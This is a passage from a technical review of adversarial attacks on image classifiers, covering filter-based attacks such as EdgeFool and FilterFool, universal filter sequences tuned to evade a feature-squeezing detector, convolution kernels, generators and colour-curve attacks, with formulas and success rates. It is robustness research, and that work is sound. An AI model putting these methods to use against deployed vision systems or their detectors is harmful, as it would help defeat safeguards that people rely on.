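The network has seven layers that scan the image with 3-by-3-pixel filters and each produce 24 intermediate images, followed by a layer that combines these into the three colour channels. Layers of this size have about 32,000 weights in total, fewer than the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel image or the 50,176 free mask values in the stronger version of AVA. Some filters leave gaps of up to 32 pixels between the pixels they read, so each output pixel can depend on a region 129 pixels across.

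EdgeFool and FilterFool attack each photograph by training a network to output an altered version of it. Training stops when the classifier gives the altered photograph a wrong label. The next photograph needs its own training, which in FilterFool can take up to 3,000 rounds. A generator in the usual sense instead learns from many images and can then alter a new one in a single pass.

The network describes the change to one image, as the four lens settings do in AVA. An attacker could instead adjust the pixels of S directly under the same loss. Shamsabadi and colleagues don't test that option, so it is unclear how much the network contributes. It plausibly helps because it applies the same weights at every position and so treats similar textures alike. In the examples Shamsabadi and colleagues show, EdgeFool's changes follow the picture's outlines and textures, while those of the noise attack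 BIM are unrelated to the picture's content.

### FilterFool: imitating any chosen filter

EdgeFool has sharpening built into its formula. FilterFool replaces the formula with an example. An ordinary image filter first produces an edited picture, and the network learns to reproduce the difference between that picture and the original:

δ_e = filtered image − original image

The network outputs its own difference δ, and the adversarial image is the original plus δ. Because the attack needs only the filter's output, it never has to compute gradients through the filter, and an attacker can swap in another filter easily. Shamsabadi and colleagues tried four:

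- Gamma correction raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/γ. With γ = 0.5, a mid-grey of 128 darkens to 64, and with γ = 5 it brightens to 222.
- Log transformation spreads out dark values and compresses bright ones, which lifts the shadows.
- Linear detail enhancement adds α times the detail layer to the image, so α = 1 doubles every detail. The detail comes from L0 smoothing, as in EdgeFool.
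- Nonlinear detail enhancement uses EdgeFool's sigmoid formula with the same settings.

Unlike EdgeFool, FilterFool does not restore the original a and b channels at the end. Its network can change red, green and blue freely, and only the training loss penalises shifts in colours that the filter would leave unchanged.

That part of the loss, the structure loss, has two terms:

structure loss = ‖δ − δ_e‖² + 0.01 · (1 − SSIM(δ, δ_e))

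The first is the squared error. The second is based on SSIM, the structural similarity index. Shamsabadi and colleagues add it because squared error alone can leave visible faults in areas without texture. SSIM multiplies three comparisons of the two differences: how close their means are, how similar their amounts of variation are, and how closely they rise and fall together. It equals 1 when the differences are identical.

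As printed, though, the formula computes each mean and spread over all pixels and colour channels together. SSIM software usually computes them in small windows and averages the results, which penalises a fault in one patch of sky. A single calculation over the whole picture gives such a patch little weight, so the second term would be less effective than intended unless the experiments used windows.

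Training stops once the classifier misclassifies the image and the structure loss is below a limit, which is 0.0005 for gamma correction, 0.003 for log transformation and 0.04 for detail enhancement. If these are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit for detail enhancement is very loose, since a typical error of 0.17, or 44 levels, would pass. The images stay much closer to the filtered ones than this limit requires. For nonlinear detail enhancement, the SSIM between FilterFool's images and the plainly filtered ones averages 0.97 to 0.98, depending on the classifier.

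### Why another dog breed is a weak error

ImageNet's 1,000 labels include a group of 130 for dogs. An attack that changes the predicted label from "Irish terrier" to "Irish setter" counts as a success under the usual definition, although most people wouldn't consider this a failure of vision. The margin loss makes such results more likely because the label with the second-highest score is usually similar to the original and is therefore the easiest to push to the top.

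EdgeFool caused ResNet50 to name a different breed for 351 of the 390 dog pictures in the test set (90%). BIM did so for 336 and ColorFool for 317.

An attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's original label, even if that label was wrong. Many of these attacks therefore also "succeed" on images the classifier had already mislabelled. ResNet50 labelled 72.6% of the unaltered test images correctly. BIM changed the label of every image, yet 8.2% of the altered images were labelled correctly, so the attack had corrected those labels. After EdgeFool, 8.5% of the images were labelled correctly. EdgeFool failed to change the label of only 1.9%, so it must have corrected at least 6.6%.

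FilterFool's semantic adversarial loss is designed to cause more serious errors. Shamsabadi and colleagues divide the 1,000 labels into 11 groups using WordNet, a database of how words relate in meaning.

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Devices | 172 |
| Dogs | 130 |
| Implements, containers and miscellaneous objects | 117 |
| Clothes and coverings | 92 |
| Structures and furnishings | 90 |
| Other mammals | 88 |
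| Vehicles | 68 |
| Food, plants and fungi | 63 |
| Invertebrates | 61 |
| Reptiles, fish and amphibians | 60 |
| Birds | 59 |

The loss adds up the scores of all labels in the original label's group, counting negative scores as zero, and subtracts the highest score outside the group:

semantic loss = (sum of positive scores in the group) − (highest score outside it)

Suppose a picture of an Irish terrier scores 9 for that breed, 8 for Irish setter, 6 for Airedale and 2 for orangutan, with all other scores below zero. The margin loss is 9 − 8 = 1, so a small change to the picture is enough to get it classified as an Irish setter. The semantic loss is 9 + 8 + 6 − 2 = 21, and trading one breed's score for another's doesn't lower it. The attack has to reduce the scores of all three breeds and raise the score of something that isn't a dog. If the breeds' scores fall to 3, 2 and 1 while the orangutan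 score rises to 8, the loss is −2 and the classifier labels the picture an orangutan.

The published software, smartcameras' *FilterFool*, includes examples of this kind, in which the classifier's label changes from macaw to Irish setter, from crane to mower and from Irish terrier to orangutan.

To isolate the effect of the semantic loss, Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran FilterFool with the ordinary margin loss. With nonlinear detail enhancement, that version left the correct label among ResNet50's five highest-scoring labels for 81.4% of images, compared with 90.6% for the original images and 84.0% for EdgeFool. When FilterFool used the semantic loss, the figure fell to 2.6%. This matters because many applications show or use several candidate labels, and an attack that only swaps the first two would do little harm to them.

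The 11 groups are a crude measure of how serious an error is. Mistaking a dog for a cat counts as a change of group, but mistaking a shark for a frog doesn't. Many of the group changes that other attacks cause are between devices and containers, and some of those objects look and work alike. Shamsabadi and colleagues also scored how closely two labels are related in WordNet, and by that measure FilterFool again did more damage than EdgeFool and ColorFool. The score doesn't depend on the 11 groups, though both come from WordNet.

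A simpler way to get distant errors is to aim for the label that the classifier considers least likely. When BIM did this, the new label belonged to another group for 96.9% to 97.5% of images, depending on the classifier, even though the loss didn't include groups. But on a measure covering the ten highest-scoring labels, FilterFool with linear detail enhancement still succeeded for 95% of images, compared with 58% for the least-likely version of BIM.

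### How often the attacks succeed

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested both attacks on the same 3,000 ImageNet pictures, three from each class. The classifiers, which had no defences in these tests, were ResNet50, the smaller ResNet18, and AlexNet, an older network from 2012. The table gives white-box success rates in per cent, first for any change of label and then for a change to a label in another of the 11 groups.

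| Attack | ResNet50, any label | ResNet18, any label | AlexNet, any label | ResNet50, other group | ResNet18, other group | AlexNet, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeFool | 98.1 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 48.3 |
| FilterFool, nonlinear detail | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FilterFool, linear detail (α = 1) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FilterFool, log transformation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
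| FilterFool, gamma (γ = 0.5) | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

The choice of filter makes almost no difference to these rates. EdgeFool and FilterFool have nearly the same first rate but differ widely on the second, as more than half of EdgeFool's altered images stay in their original group. EdgeFool was not designed to move images out of their group, and its results are close to those of other attacks that use the margin loss or a similar loss. BIM, for example, moved 40.5% of images to another group on ResNet50.

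Shamsabadi and colleagues also tried EdgeFool on 3,000 pictures from a collection of scene photographs, covering 60 kinds of private places. Here the attack has a benign use, since people could alter their photographs before posting them so that automatic systems cannot sort them by the kind of place they show.

### How much the filters do by themselves

Unlike the AVA paper, the FilterFool paper reports how often the untuned effect causes errors. Without a small trained network or any attack, the plain filters changed ResNet50's label for the following shares of images.

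| Plain filter | Labels changed on ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| Log transformation | 6% |
| Nonlinear detail enhancement | 29% |
| Gamma correction (γ = 5) | 39% |
| Linear detail enhancement (α = 5) | 51% |

Only the first two rows can be compared directly with the attacks in the previous table, because the last two use much stronger settings. With nonlinear detail enhancement, sharpening alone accounts for up to 29 of the 100 percentage points, a substantial effect for an edit that doesn't use the classifier. That is about three times the success rate of AVA's four-setting version against the same type of network, though the pictures were different and success was counted differently.

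The clearest case is log transformation, where the plain filter changes 6% of labels and FilterFool's imitation changes 100%, although both have an SSIM of 0.97 with the original image. Nearly all of FilterFool's success must therefore come from the small deviations that the network adds to the filter's effect. Shamsabadi and colleagues also attribute the high rates to small differences guided by the classifier's gradients.

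BIM fools all three classifiers every time without a filter, so in a white-box attack the filter mainly disguises the change. Any advantage edge enhancement has over noise must be in how the images look, or in how well they fool other classifiers and withstand defences such as median filtering, which smooths away some of the enhanced detail. The EdgeFool paper leaves a formal test of appearance with viewers to future work, and FilterFool's viewers compared its images with ordinary filtered images rather than with unedited photographs.

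Neither paper compares its results with a simpler attack, which would sharpen a photograph with an ordinary filter and then run PGD on the result with a small L∞ limit. This would produce a sharpened-looking picture, with a known maximum size for the noise, without training a separate network. The comparison could show whether training one is worth the extra work.

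## Filters and generators prepared once and used on many images

EdgeFool and FilterFool have to train a new network for every photograph. Other attacks do a search or training run once, then apply the result to any number of new images. If the preparation takes T seconds and each image afterwards takes c seconds, n images take T + n·c seconds. An attack that spends C seconds optimising each image takes n·C seconds, so preparation saves time once n exceeds T/(C − c). With ten hours of preparation, 0.1 seconds per image afterwards and 10 seconds per image for the alternative, that happens after about 3,600 images.

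Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single, very faint noise pattern that made networks mislabel most of the natural photographs it was added to. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, extended the idea to changes such as a slight spatial distortion. Their method, which can combine distortion with noise, reached success rates of up to 90.9% on CIFAR10 and 99.24% on ImageNet. A photographic filter could also serve as a universal attack, because its settings can stay the same while its effect varies with the content of each picture.

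### Sequences of photographic filters

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, looked for a sequence of ordinary filters that fools a classifier on most images. They rebuilt five filters in the style of the photo-sharing app Instagram:

- Clarendon lightens bright areas, darkens dark ones and slightly raises saturation and contrast.
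- Juno intensifies yellows and reds.
- Reyes lowers the saturation and brightens the picture for an old-time look.
- Gingham strongly reduces highlights and saturation and adds a soft white lens effect.
- Lark raises the exposure, accentuates blues and greens and mutes reds.

Each filter has two settings. The intensity α controls the effect itself, for example how much yellow and red Juno adds. The strength s blends the filtered image x* with the original x:

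output = (1 − s) · x + s · x*

If a filter raises a pixel from 100 to 160, applying it at a strength of 0.5 gives 130. A candidate attack consists of an ordered list of filters, each written as an integer, and a list of their settings. Each filter has two settings, so five filters need ten.

The search is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, recombines them and retains the best. It runs as follows.

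1. Start with ten random sequences and set every parameter to 1.
2. Pick two sequences at random and join the beginning of one to the end of the other, settings included. Sometimes replace a filter with another that has random settings.
3. Tune the settings of each new sequence in a second, inner search.
4. Apply each new sequence to a batch of 100 images and measure how it does on two objectives.
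5. Keep the best ten of the old and new sequences and return to step 2.

The first objective is the success rate, the share of images whose label changes. The second is the share that a detector flags. Baia and colleagues used feature squeezing, a detector that compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for simplified copies, such as a smoothed copy or one with only 32 levels per colour. If the outputs differ too much, the detector flags the image as an attack.

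The algorithm compares sequences on the two objectives separately. It ranks one sequence above another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. A sequence with 60% success and 3% detection ranks above one with 55% and 4%, but ties with one with 70% and 6%. Among tied sequences, the algorithm favours those that differ most from the rest.

The method needs the classifier's labels and the detector's decisions but no gradients, so it works with black-box access. Preparing the filters takes many queries. The standard settings imply roughly 90,000 classifications (six rounds, ten new sequences per round, about 15 trials of the filter settings per sequence and 100 images per trial), plus the queries to the detector. After that, attacking a new image only requires applying the filters.

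Baia and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. They ran the search on 200 images and tested the result on 9,800 others. They tried three versions of the inner search: a second genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy that moves the settings towards random variations that did well, and a simple tournament between the current settings and a random alternative.

| Inner search | Success on the 200 search images (%) | Success on 9,800 new images (%) | Detected among the new successes (%) |
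|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 70.0 | 63.7 | 3.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 68.5 | 63.8 | 3.4 |
| Tournament | 61.0 | 56.3 | 4.5 |

Success drops by only about five or six points on new images, probably because ten settings are too few to overfit to 200 pictures. The low detection rate is also plausible, because colour and contrast changes survive smoothing, so the classifier tends to make the same mistake on the image and its smoothed copy. For comparison, the detector's inventors reported that it caught 84.5% of images from earlier attacks on CIFAR10.

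Longer sequences did not always change more labels. With the evolution strategy, sequences of three filters changed 46.5% of labels on the search images, sequences of four changed 43.5%, and sequences of five changed 70%. Each filter could appear only once, so a sequence of five used all the available filters, and only their order and settings varied.

These rates are much higher than the 6% to 13% that AVA's lens formula reached on CIFAR10, even though AVA tunes its settings to each image. But the networks were different, and the filters change colour and contrast as well as brightness. Baia and colleagues did not compare their tuned sequence with the same filters at ordinary settings. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that plain filters with no attack changed up to 51% of ResNet50's labels, so the search may account for only part of the 64%.

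In a follow-up, *Combining Attack Success Rate and Detection Rate for effective Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Baia, Milani and Poggioni (2021) added image quality as a third objective. They trained a network to reproduce unaltered images and used its error on a filtered image as a sign of excessive editing. With a larger set of filters and more rounds, the success rate on new images was 71.9% for sequences of five filters and 79.5% for sequences of seven, and the detector still caught fewer than 3%. But some pictures came out "dull and sandblasted", and the quality measure did not flag them, possibly because a low-contrast picture is easy to reproduce, which keeps the error small.

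Both 2021 papers tested images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which are too small to show whether a full-sized photograph would still look natural. *Lie to Me* (Baia, Biondi and colleagues, 2022) later used the same evolutionary search to hide facial expressions from emotion-recognition software. Baia's thesis, *One-for-Many* (2023), added edge enhancement and gradual changes of light to the filters, and its search can also run on a single image. Evolutionary searches for universal attacks remain uncommon, according to *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), which evolves noise rather than filters.

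### A single convolution kernel

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, reduced the prepared part of the attack to 27 numbers. Their attack uses a convolution kernel, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the attack multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights, adds up the products and adds the sum to the middle pixel:

x′ = x + (x ∗ k)

Here ∗ stands for convolution and k for the kernel. The kernel has 27 weights, with a 3 by 3 grid for each of the three colour channels.

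The idea came from research on explaining networks. Maps of the pixels that matter most to a network's decision often look like edge drawings, and under some conditions these maps are equivalent to the gradient. Warnecke and Rieck therefore first tried subtracting the output of a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that requires no training and no access to a classifier. This fooled all three of their networks on some images, but random noise of equal strength did better on VGG-13, about equally well on ResNet50 and only slightly worse on Inception-V3.

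They then optimised the kernel itself, looking for the weights that minimise

−Σ J(x + x ∗ k) + λ · ‖k‖²

The sum runs over the training images, and J is the classifier's loss for the label it gave the original image. The second term keeps the weights small. Training takes 25 passes over 100 to 3,000 photographs and requires a classifier's gradients. Afterwards, applying the filter to a new image takes one convolution, which is far less computation than classifying the image.

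One of the resulting kernels for ResNet50, rescaled so that its largest weight has size 1, has −1 in the centre, about 0.8 for the four direct neighbours and about −0.5 for the four diagonal neighbours. In an area of even colour these weights nearly cancel, so the image barely changes. A single bright pixel gets darker while its direct neighbours get brighter. The kernel therefore distorts fine detail and leaves smooth areas mostly unchanged, which fits the blurred spots Warnecke and Rieck noticed in their more strongly altered images.

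They controlled the strength by trying many values of λ and choosing kernels with a given peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel change)

A PSNR of 30 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels, and 20 dB to 25.5 levels. Fixing the PSNR limits the average size of the change, much as an L2 norm does. The PSNR target applies to the kernel's overall effect, so a photograph of gravel may change more than one of the sky. The method therefore falls between norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks. Warnecke and Rieck call the changes at 30 dB imperceptible, but they did not test this with viewers. People in Sen and colleagues' study noticed noise of only about 2 levels per value.

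At 20 dB, a kernel trained on 100 photographs fooled VGG-13 on 56% of test images, compared with 27% for the Sobel filter. Training on 1,000 photographs gave twice the Sobel filter's success rate on ResNet50 and three times its rate on Inception-V3. The overall figures are less certain because the abstract gives 30% to 80% for 3-by-3 kernels, while the introduction gives 45% to 94%. The text also gives no absolute success rate at 30 dB. The preprint seems unfinished, since it has the letters X and Y in place of the number of wrong labels that occurred.

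With a 5-by-5 kernel at 30 dB, 39.1% of the successful attacks on ResNet50 made the network label the image "window screen". The kernel probably adds a fine mesh to textured areas, and the network classifies the mesh instead of the subject.

Warnecke and Rieck measured how well kernels transfer between networks by dividing each kernel's success on a network by the success of the kernel trained for that network. The table gives the results as percentages for every pairing of different networks. Each kernel scores 100% on its own network by definition.

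| Kernel trained on | Kernel used on | Result at 20 dB | Result at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | ResNet | 102 | 98 |
| VGG | Inception | 96 | 102 |
| ResNet | VGG | 93 | 50 |
| ResNet | Inception | 82 | 51 |
| Inception | VGG | 86 | 91 |
| Inception | ResNet | 69 | 75 |

Each value is a percentage of the fooling rate achieved by the target network's own kernel. If the kernel trained for Inception fooled it on 30% of images, a value of 96 would mean a transfer rate of about 29%. Kernels trained on VGG lose almost none of their effect on the other two networks, presumably because 27 weights can hold little that is specific to one network. The ResNet kernel is an exception at 30 dB, where it loses about half its effect on other networks. Values can exceed 100 because the kernels differ slightly in strength. At 20 dB, for example, the VGG kernel changes images slightly more than the ResNet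 kernel.

### Trained generators

A kernel applies the same weights to every picture, while a generator is a larger network that can produce a different alteration for each one. Warnecke and Rieck cite earlier generators with 3.4 million to 233.7 million weights. Most of these generators add noise. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes an early one that learns to turn a random pattern into universal noise. Its training loss is −log(H), where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the correct label, so training increases H.

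The attacker usually trains the generator against a known classifier, called a surrogate, and then uses it on new images and unknown classifiers (*Dual-Flow*, 2025). The noise generator in *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains on a single graphics card for 50 rounds of 65,000 images each. After that, each new image needs one pass through the generator.

In *Scale-Free and Task-Generic Attack* (ICASSP 2024), Gao, Lin and colleagues built a generator for visible effects, namely rain streaks, raindrops, snowflakes and dirt on the lens. Its output has no norm bound. The attack is "scale-free" because it can cover an image of any size with a pattern assembled from square patches. In a grid of five by five patches, a first network fills the nine patches in odd rows and odd columns. A second network fills the six gaps in those rows, guided by the patches on either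 side. A third fills the remaining ten, guided by the patches above and below. The attack then crops the pattern to the size of the photograph.

Gao and colleagues trained the three networks against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated patches from patches of a real pattern. Part of the loss compares random crops that cross the borders between patches, to make the joins smooth. This training doesn't use a classifier, so the generator learns to draw convincing rain but not to fool a classifier.

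Only the appearance of the drops or flakes is prepared in advance, and each new image still needs its own search with white-box access to the classifier. The generator takes random numbers (latent codes) that determine where the drops or flakes fall, and the attack repeatedly adjusts these codes along the gradient of the classifier's loss. After each step, the attack also rescales every code to lie between 0 and 1, although training drew the codes from a bell curve centred on 0. This may push the codes outside the range for which the generator learned to produce realistic patterns.

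On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the four patterns reduced ResNet18's accuracy from 67.3% to between 2.1% and 4.3%. AVA's version with free mask values reduced it to 4.2%, and ColorFool reduced it to 9.3%. Gao and colleagues do not give the accuracy for rain or snow generated from random codes, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the search.

Recent attacks that change the lighting also use a ready-made relighting network and run a separate search for every picture. In *Light as Deception*, ChatGPT proposes the colour and direction of the starting light, and an optimiser then refines these settings and a reference image of the light. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes a search over the arrangement of several light sources. One penalty, based on LPIPS, keeps the image close to the original, and another stops all the lights from ending up in the same place. The attack on face-swapping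 software in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes the light with nine numbers, fixes the two that control overall brightness and optimises the other seven, then adds noise under an L∞ limit.

### What a shared alteration loses

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, give the clearest measure of what an attack loses when it stops adapting to each picture. Their method edits photographs through written instructions, for example to change the weather, the background or the colour of a surface. A language model proposes instructions, an image editor carries them out, and the classifier's scores guide the next proposals, with at most 100 queries per image. Song and colleagues then applied the successful instructions, unchanged, to new photographs of the same class. The success rates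 on three recent networks, in per cent, were:

| Network | New search for each image | Instructions reused on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | 89.3 | 36.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2 | 34.6 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9 | 39.4 |

The two columns are based on different photographs and different counting rules. In the second column, classes for which the search found no instruction count as failures, which lowers the rates, but images that the network mislabelled before editing seem to count as successes, which raises them. The gap of about 50 points is still large, especially since each reused instruction is specific to one class, whereas Baia and colleagues' filters and Warnecke and Rieck's kernel have to work for every class.

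A generator can adapt, but it needs training images and a surrogate classifier, and preparing it doesn't always make later images quick to attack. Song and colleagues timed four noise attacks that train a model beforehand and then also query the target. The one with the longest preparation, more than 19 hours, was also the slowest afterwards, at about 17.5 minutes per image. Their own method took 26 seconds per image. It needed no preparation, but only because other organisations had already trained the editor and the language model.

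A generator that takes a photograph and outputs filter settings in one pass would adapt to each image with little computation. Such networks have existed for years for ordinary retouching. The one in *Exposure* (2017) has four convolutional layers followed by two small ones, and its output determines which filters to apply to each picture and with what settings. An attacker could train a similar network to mislead a classifier, but nobody seems to have published such an attack. Its success would probably depend on the filters. Such a generator can hardly beat a thorough search for the best settings on each image, and even that kind of search seldom succeeded with AVA's lens formula.

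## Colour and lightness attacks

A colour attack can succeed with two adjustable settings, whereas AVA's lens formula seldom succeeds with four. Between 2018 and 2022 researchers published a series of colour attacks, mostly to avoid the odd colours that earlier attacks produced. The Adversarial Lightness Attack (ALA) then changed only how light or dark each tone is, not its colour.

### One colour shift for the whole picture

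Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, introduced what Fazlija and colleagues call the first unrestricted attack based on colour. Later papers usually call it SemanticAdv. It works in the HSV colour space, which describes a pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how strong the colour is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue values). The attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation of every pixel:

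new H = (H + δ_H) mod 1

new S = S + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1

The value V stays the same. Hue runs in a circle from 0 to 1, so a shift past 1 starts again at red. The attack finds δ_H and δ_S by trial and error, without gradients, in at most 1,000 trials per image. Each trial draws δ_H from the whole colour wheel and δ_S from a range that starts at zero and slowly widens. The attack stops as soon as the model mislabels the image.

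SemanticAdv reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first trial, which changes only the hue, was enough to fool the network. AVA's lens formula was far less effective on CIFAR10, but its settings could vary only within narrow limits, while SemanticAdv can shift the hue to any point on the colour wheel.

Hosseini and Poovendran justify such strong changes with the "shape bias" of human vision, the finding that people name objects by shape more than by colour. This is a good reason to expect that viewers will still recognise a blue frog as a frog, but not that they will take the picture for an ordinary photograph. Because every pixel shifts by the same amount, skin, grass and sky all change together, and the result often looks like a picture with a broken colour setting.

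Lightness can also change when V stays constant. Pure yellow and pure blue both have the highest possible V, but on the Lab scale yellow has a lightness of 97 and blue only 32. Shifting the hue by half the wheel can therefore turn a yellow flower blue and make it much darker.

### Recolouring region by region

Two of EdgeFool's authors also worked on a colour attack, which tries to confine the odd colours to places where viewers would accept them. Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, first run a segmentation network, which divides the picture into regions such as "wall", "tree" or "person". They treat people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive, because viewers know what colours these should have. The attack then shifts the a and b channels of each region by random amounts and leaves the lightness L as it was. At full strength, the shifts have these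 limits:

| Region | a channel afterwards | b channel afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Person | unchanged | unchanged |
| Vegetation | green side (0 or below) | yellow side (0 or above) |
| Sky and water | green side (0 or below) | blue side (0 or below) |
| Everything else | any shift | any shift |

The first trials apply only a small fraction of the shift they draw, and the fraction grows with each trial. If the limit is 500 trials, the 100th applies a fifth of its shift. Images that are easy to attack therefore change little.

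The ranges are rough. An orange sunset has a b channel well above zero, so the attack can only push it towards blue. The ranges also allow a vivid green sky, because a can fall far below zero while b stays near zero.

ColorFool changed ResNet50's label for 91.7% of 3,000 ImageNet pictures, compared with 88.9% for SemanticAdv. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a version that recolours everything freely, including the four sensitive categories. It reached 94.8%, so protecting areas such as faces and skies lowered the success rate by only about three percentage points. They then ran the attack 500 times on each of 13 pictures, and for most pictures the random runs usually ended at the same wrong label. The network seems prone to one particular mistake on a given picture, which many different recolourings can cause.

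In *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) examined ColorFool's images and found unrealistic colours on objects outside the four protected categories. They also found visible errors where the segmentation network had misplaced a border. For example, if the network splits the sea into two regions, each can end up a different colour.

### Steering a colourisation network

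Recolouring a picture with a network that has learned which colours look natural leaves no segmentation borders. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) uses a network designed to colour black-and-white photographs. Its attack, cAdv, gives the network the picture's lightness channel, small samples of colour called hints, and a mask that marks where the hints belong. The network then fills in the remaining colour.

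Bhattad and colleagues first tried changing the weights of the colourisation network until the classifier failed. This worked easily, but the colours were unrealistic and often typical of the wrong label. When the attack turned a grey road blue, for example, the classifier labelled the image as a tench, a fish often photographed against blue water. They therefore froze the network and used the classifier's gradients to adjust only the hints and the mask.

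The hints also protect colours that viewers expect. For every pixel, the colourisation network gives a probability for each possible colour, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided it is:

entropy = −Σ p · ln p

If the network gives a road pixel a 95% chance of being grey and a 5% chance of being brown, the entropy is 0.20. If it gives an umbrella pixel five colours with a 20% chance each, the entropy is 1.61. The attack groups the picture's colours into eight clusters, averages the entropy in each, and takes its starting hints from the original colours of the clusters with the lowest entropy. As a result, the road tends to stay grey while the umbrella can change colour. Bhattad and colleagues got the best balance with 50 hints from four clusters. With no hints the colours drifted, and with 500 the attack often produced unrealistic patches because it had to match all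 the hints and still fool the classifier.

With these settings, cAdv made ResNet50 give a label chosen in advance for 99.78% of images, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error. Its typical fault is local staining, which Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) describe in *Adversarial Color Enhancement* as abnormal patches of colour. They also note that the colourisation network can only produce images of 224 by 224 pixels.

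### Adjusting a colour curve

Zhao and colleagues avoided stains by borrowing a standard tool from photo editors, the colour curve. The curve gives every input value an output value, so two pixels with the same red value always end up with the same new red value. Their attack, Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE), builds the curve from K straight pieces and applies it to the red, green and blue channels separately. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 that falls in piece k, the new value is

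F(x) = θ_1 + … + θ_(k−1) + (K·x − (k − 1)) · θ_k

Each θ is the height that the curve gains over one piece. The heights add up to 1 and none can be negative, so brighter values stay brighter. For example, if four pieces have heights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, a value of 0.3 falls a fifth of the way along the second piece and becomes 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18. If all four heights were 0.25, it would stay at 0.3.

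ACE uses 64 pieces and minimises

margin loss + 5 · Σ (θ_i − 1/64)²

where the second term pulls the curve back towards the straight line that leaves the picture unchanged. It fooled Inception-V3 on 93.2% of images and four other networks on 98.3% to 99.9%.

The successor, the Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF), replaces this penalty with fixed limits on the heights and divides the result by their sum. At the usual setting, the steepest piece of the curve can be at most 16 times as steep as the flattest. The success rate was slightly lower, at 88.7% on Inception-V3 and 94.9% to 99.5% on the other four networks. With fixed limits, researchers can widen the limits step by step and see how the success rate changes. Zhao and colleagues also tried random curves within the same limits, which did much worse than curves tuned by gradients, even with ten times as many trials.

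In a control test with two ordinary Instagram filters, Nashville and Toaster, a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.1% on unedited images to 86.2% and 87.8%. When AdvCF adjusted its curve to imitate each filter and fool the classifier at the same time, accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%. The filters' looks therefore account for seven to nine percentage points of the loss, and the adversarial tuning for nearly 80 more.

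Curves cause no stains or false borders, but they change colours regardless of what the picture shows. If the blue curve bends strongly, every object with the same amount of blue changes with it. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives a purple river and a green sky as examples of what ACE can produce.

### Taking colours from real photographs

*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack of the same name, NCF, which takes its colours from a collection of labelled photographs. Yuan and colleagues prepared a library with 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of region, such as cars or mountains.

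1. Segment the picture, draw a random colour distribution from the library for each kind of region in it, and mix these in proportion to the regions' areas.
2. Recolour the picture so that its colours have the same averages and spreads as the mixture.
3. Repeat this for 50 mixtures and keep the one that comes closest to fooling a known classifier.
4. Fine-tune the recolouring with 15 gradient steps.
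5. Do all of this ten times and keep the best result.

The recolouring is a single formula for the whole picture,

x′ = T · (x − average of the picture) + average of the mixture

where x is a pixel's L, a and b values and T is a grid of nine numbers. With only one channel, T would be the ratio of the two spreads. If a picture's a channel has an average of 5 and a spread of 10, and the mixture has an average of −10 and a spread of 20, a pixel at 15 moves to 2 × 10 − 10 = 10. The fine-tuning in step 4 may change each of the nine numbers by at most 0.2.

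NCF applies the same T everywhere, so it gives the whole picture a palette that mountains, cars and sky would have together, rather than giving the mountains the colours of mountains from the library. This avoids ColorFool's false borders, but a small object can still take on a strange colour if the large regions around it determine the palette. Yuan and colleagues name a different limitation, that 20 distributions per region may not cover the colours that occur in reality.

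NCF fooled ResNet18 on 92.9% of images when it could use that network's gradients. In the same test SemanticAdv and ColorFool reached about 93%, ACE 99.4% and cAdv 100%. The network mislabelled 16.1% of the pictures before any attack, and these seem to count as successes for every method. On Inception-V3, which mislabelled 19.2% before any attack, the full NCF attack reached 83.8%, and picking the best of 50 mixtures without fine-tuning or repeats reached 51.6%. Natural palettes thus account for part of NCF's success, but fine-tuning and repeats add a good deal. Yuan and colleagues designed NCF mainly for transfer to unknown classifiers, where it has its main advantage.

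### ALA: a curve for lightness alone

ALA applies a curve to the L channel and leaves a and b unchanged. After rescaling L to run from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues divide it into 64 pieces and use the same formula as AdvCF. For a lightness x in piece t,

F(x) = [θ_1 + … + θ_(t−1) + (64·x − (t − 1)) · θ_t] / (θ_1 + … + θ_64)

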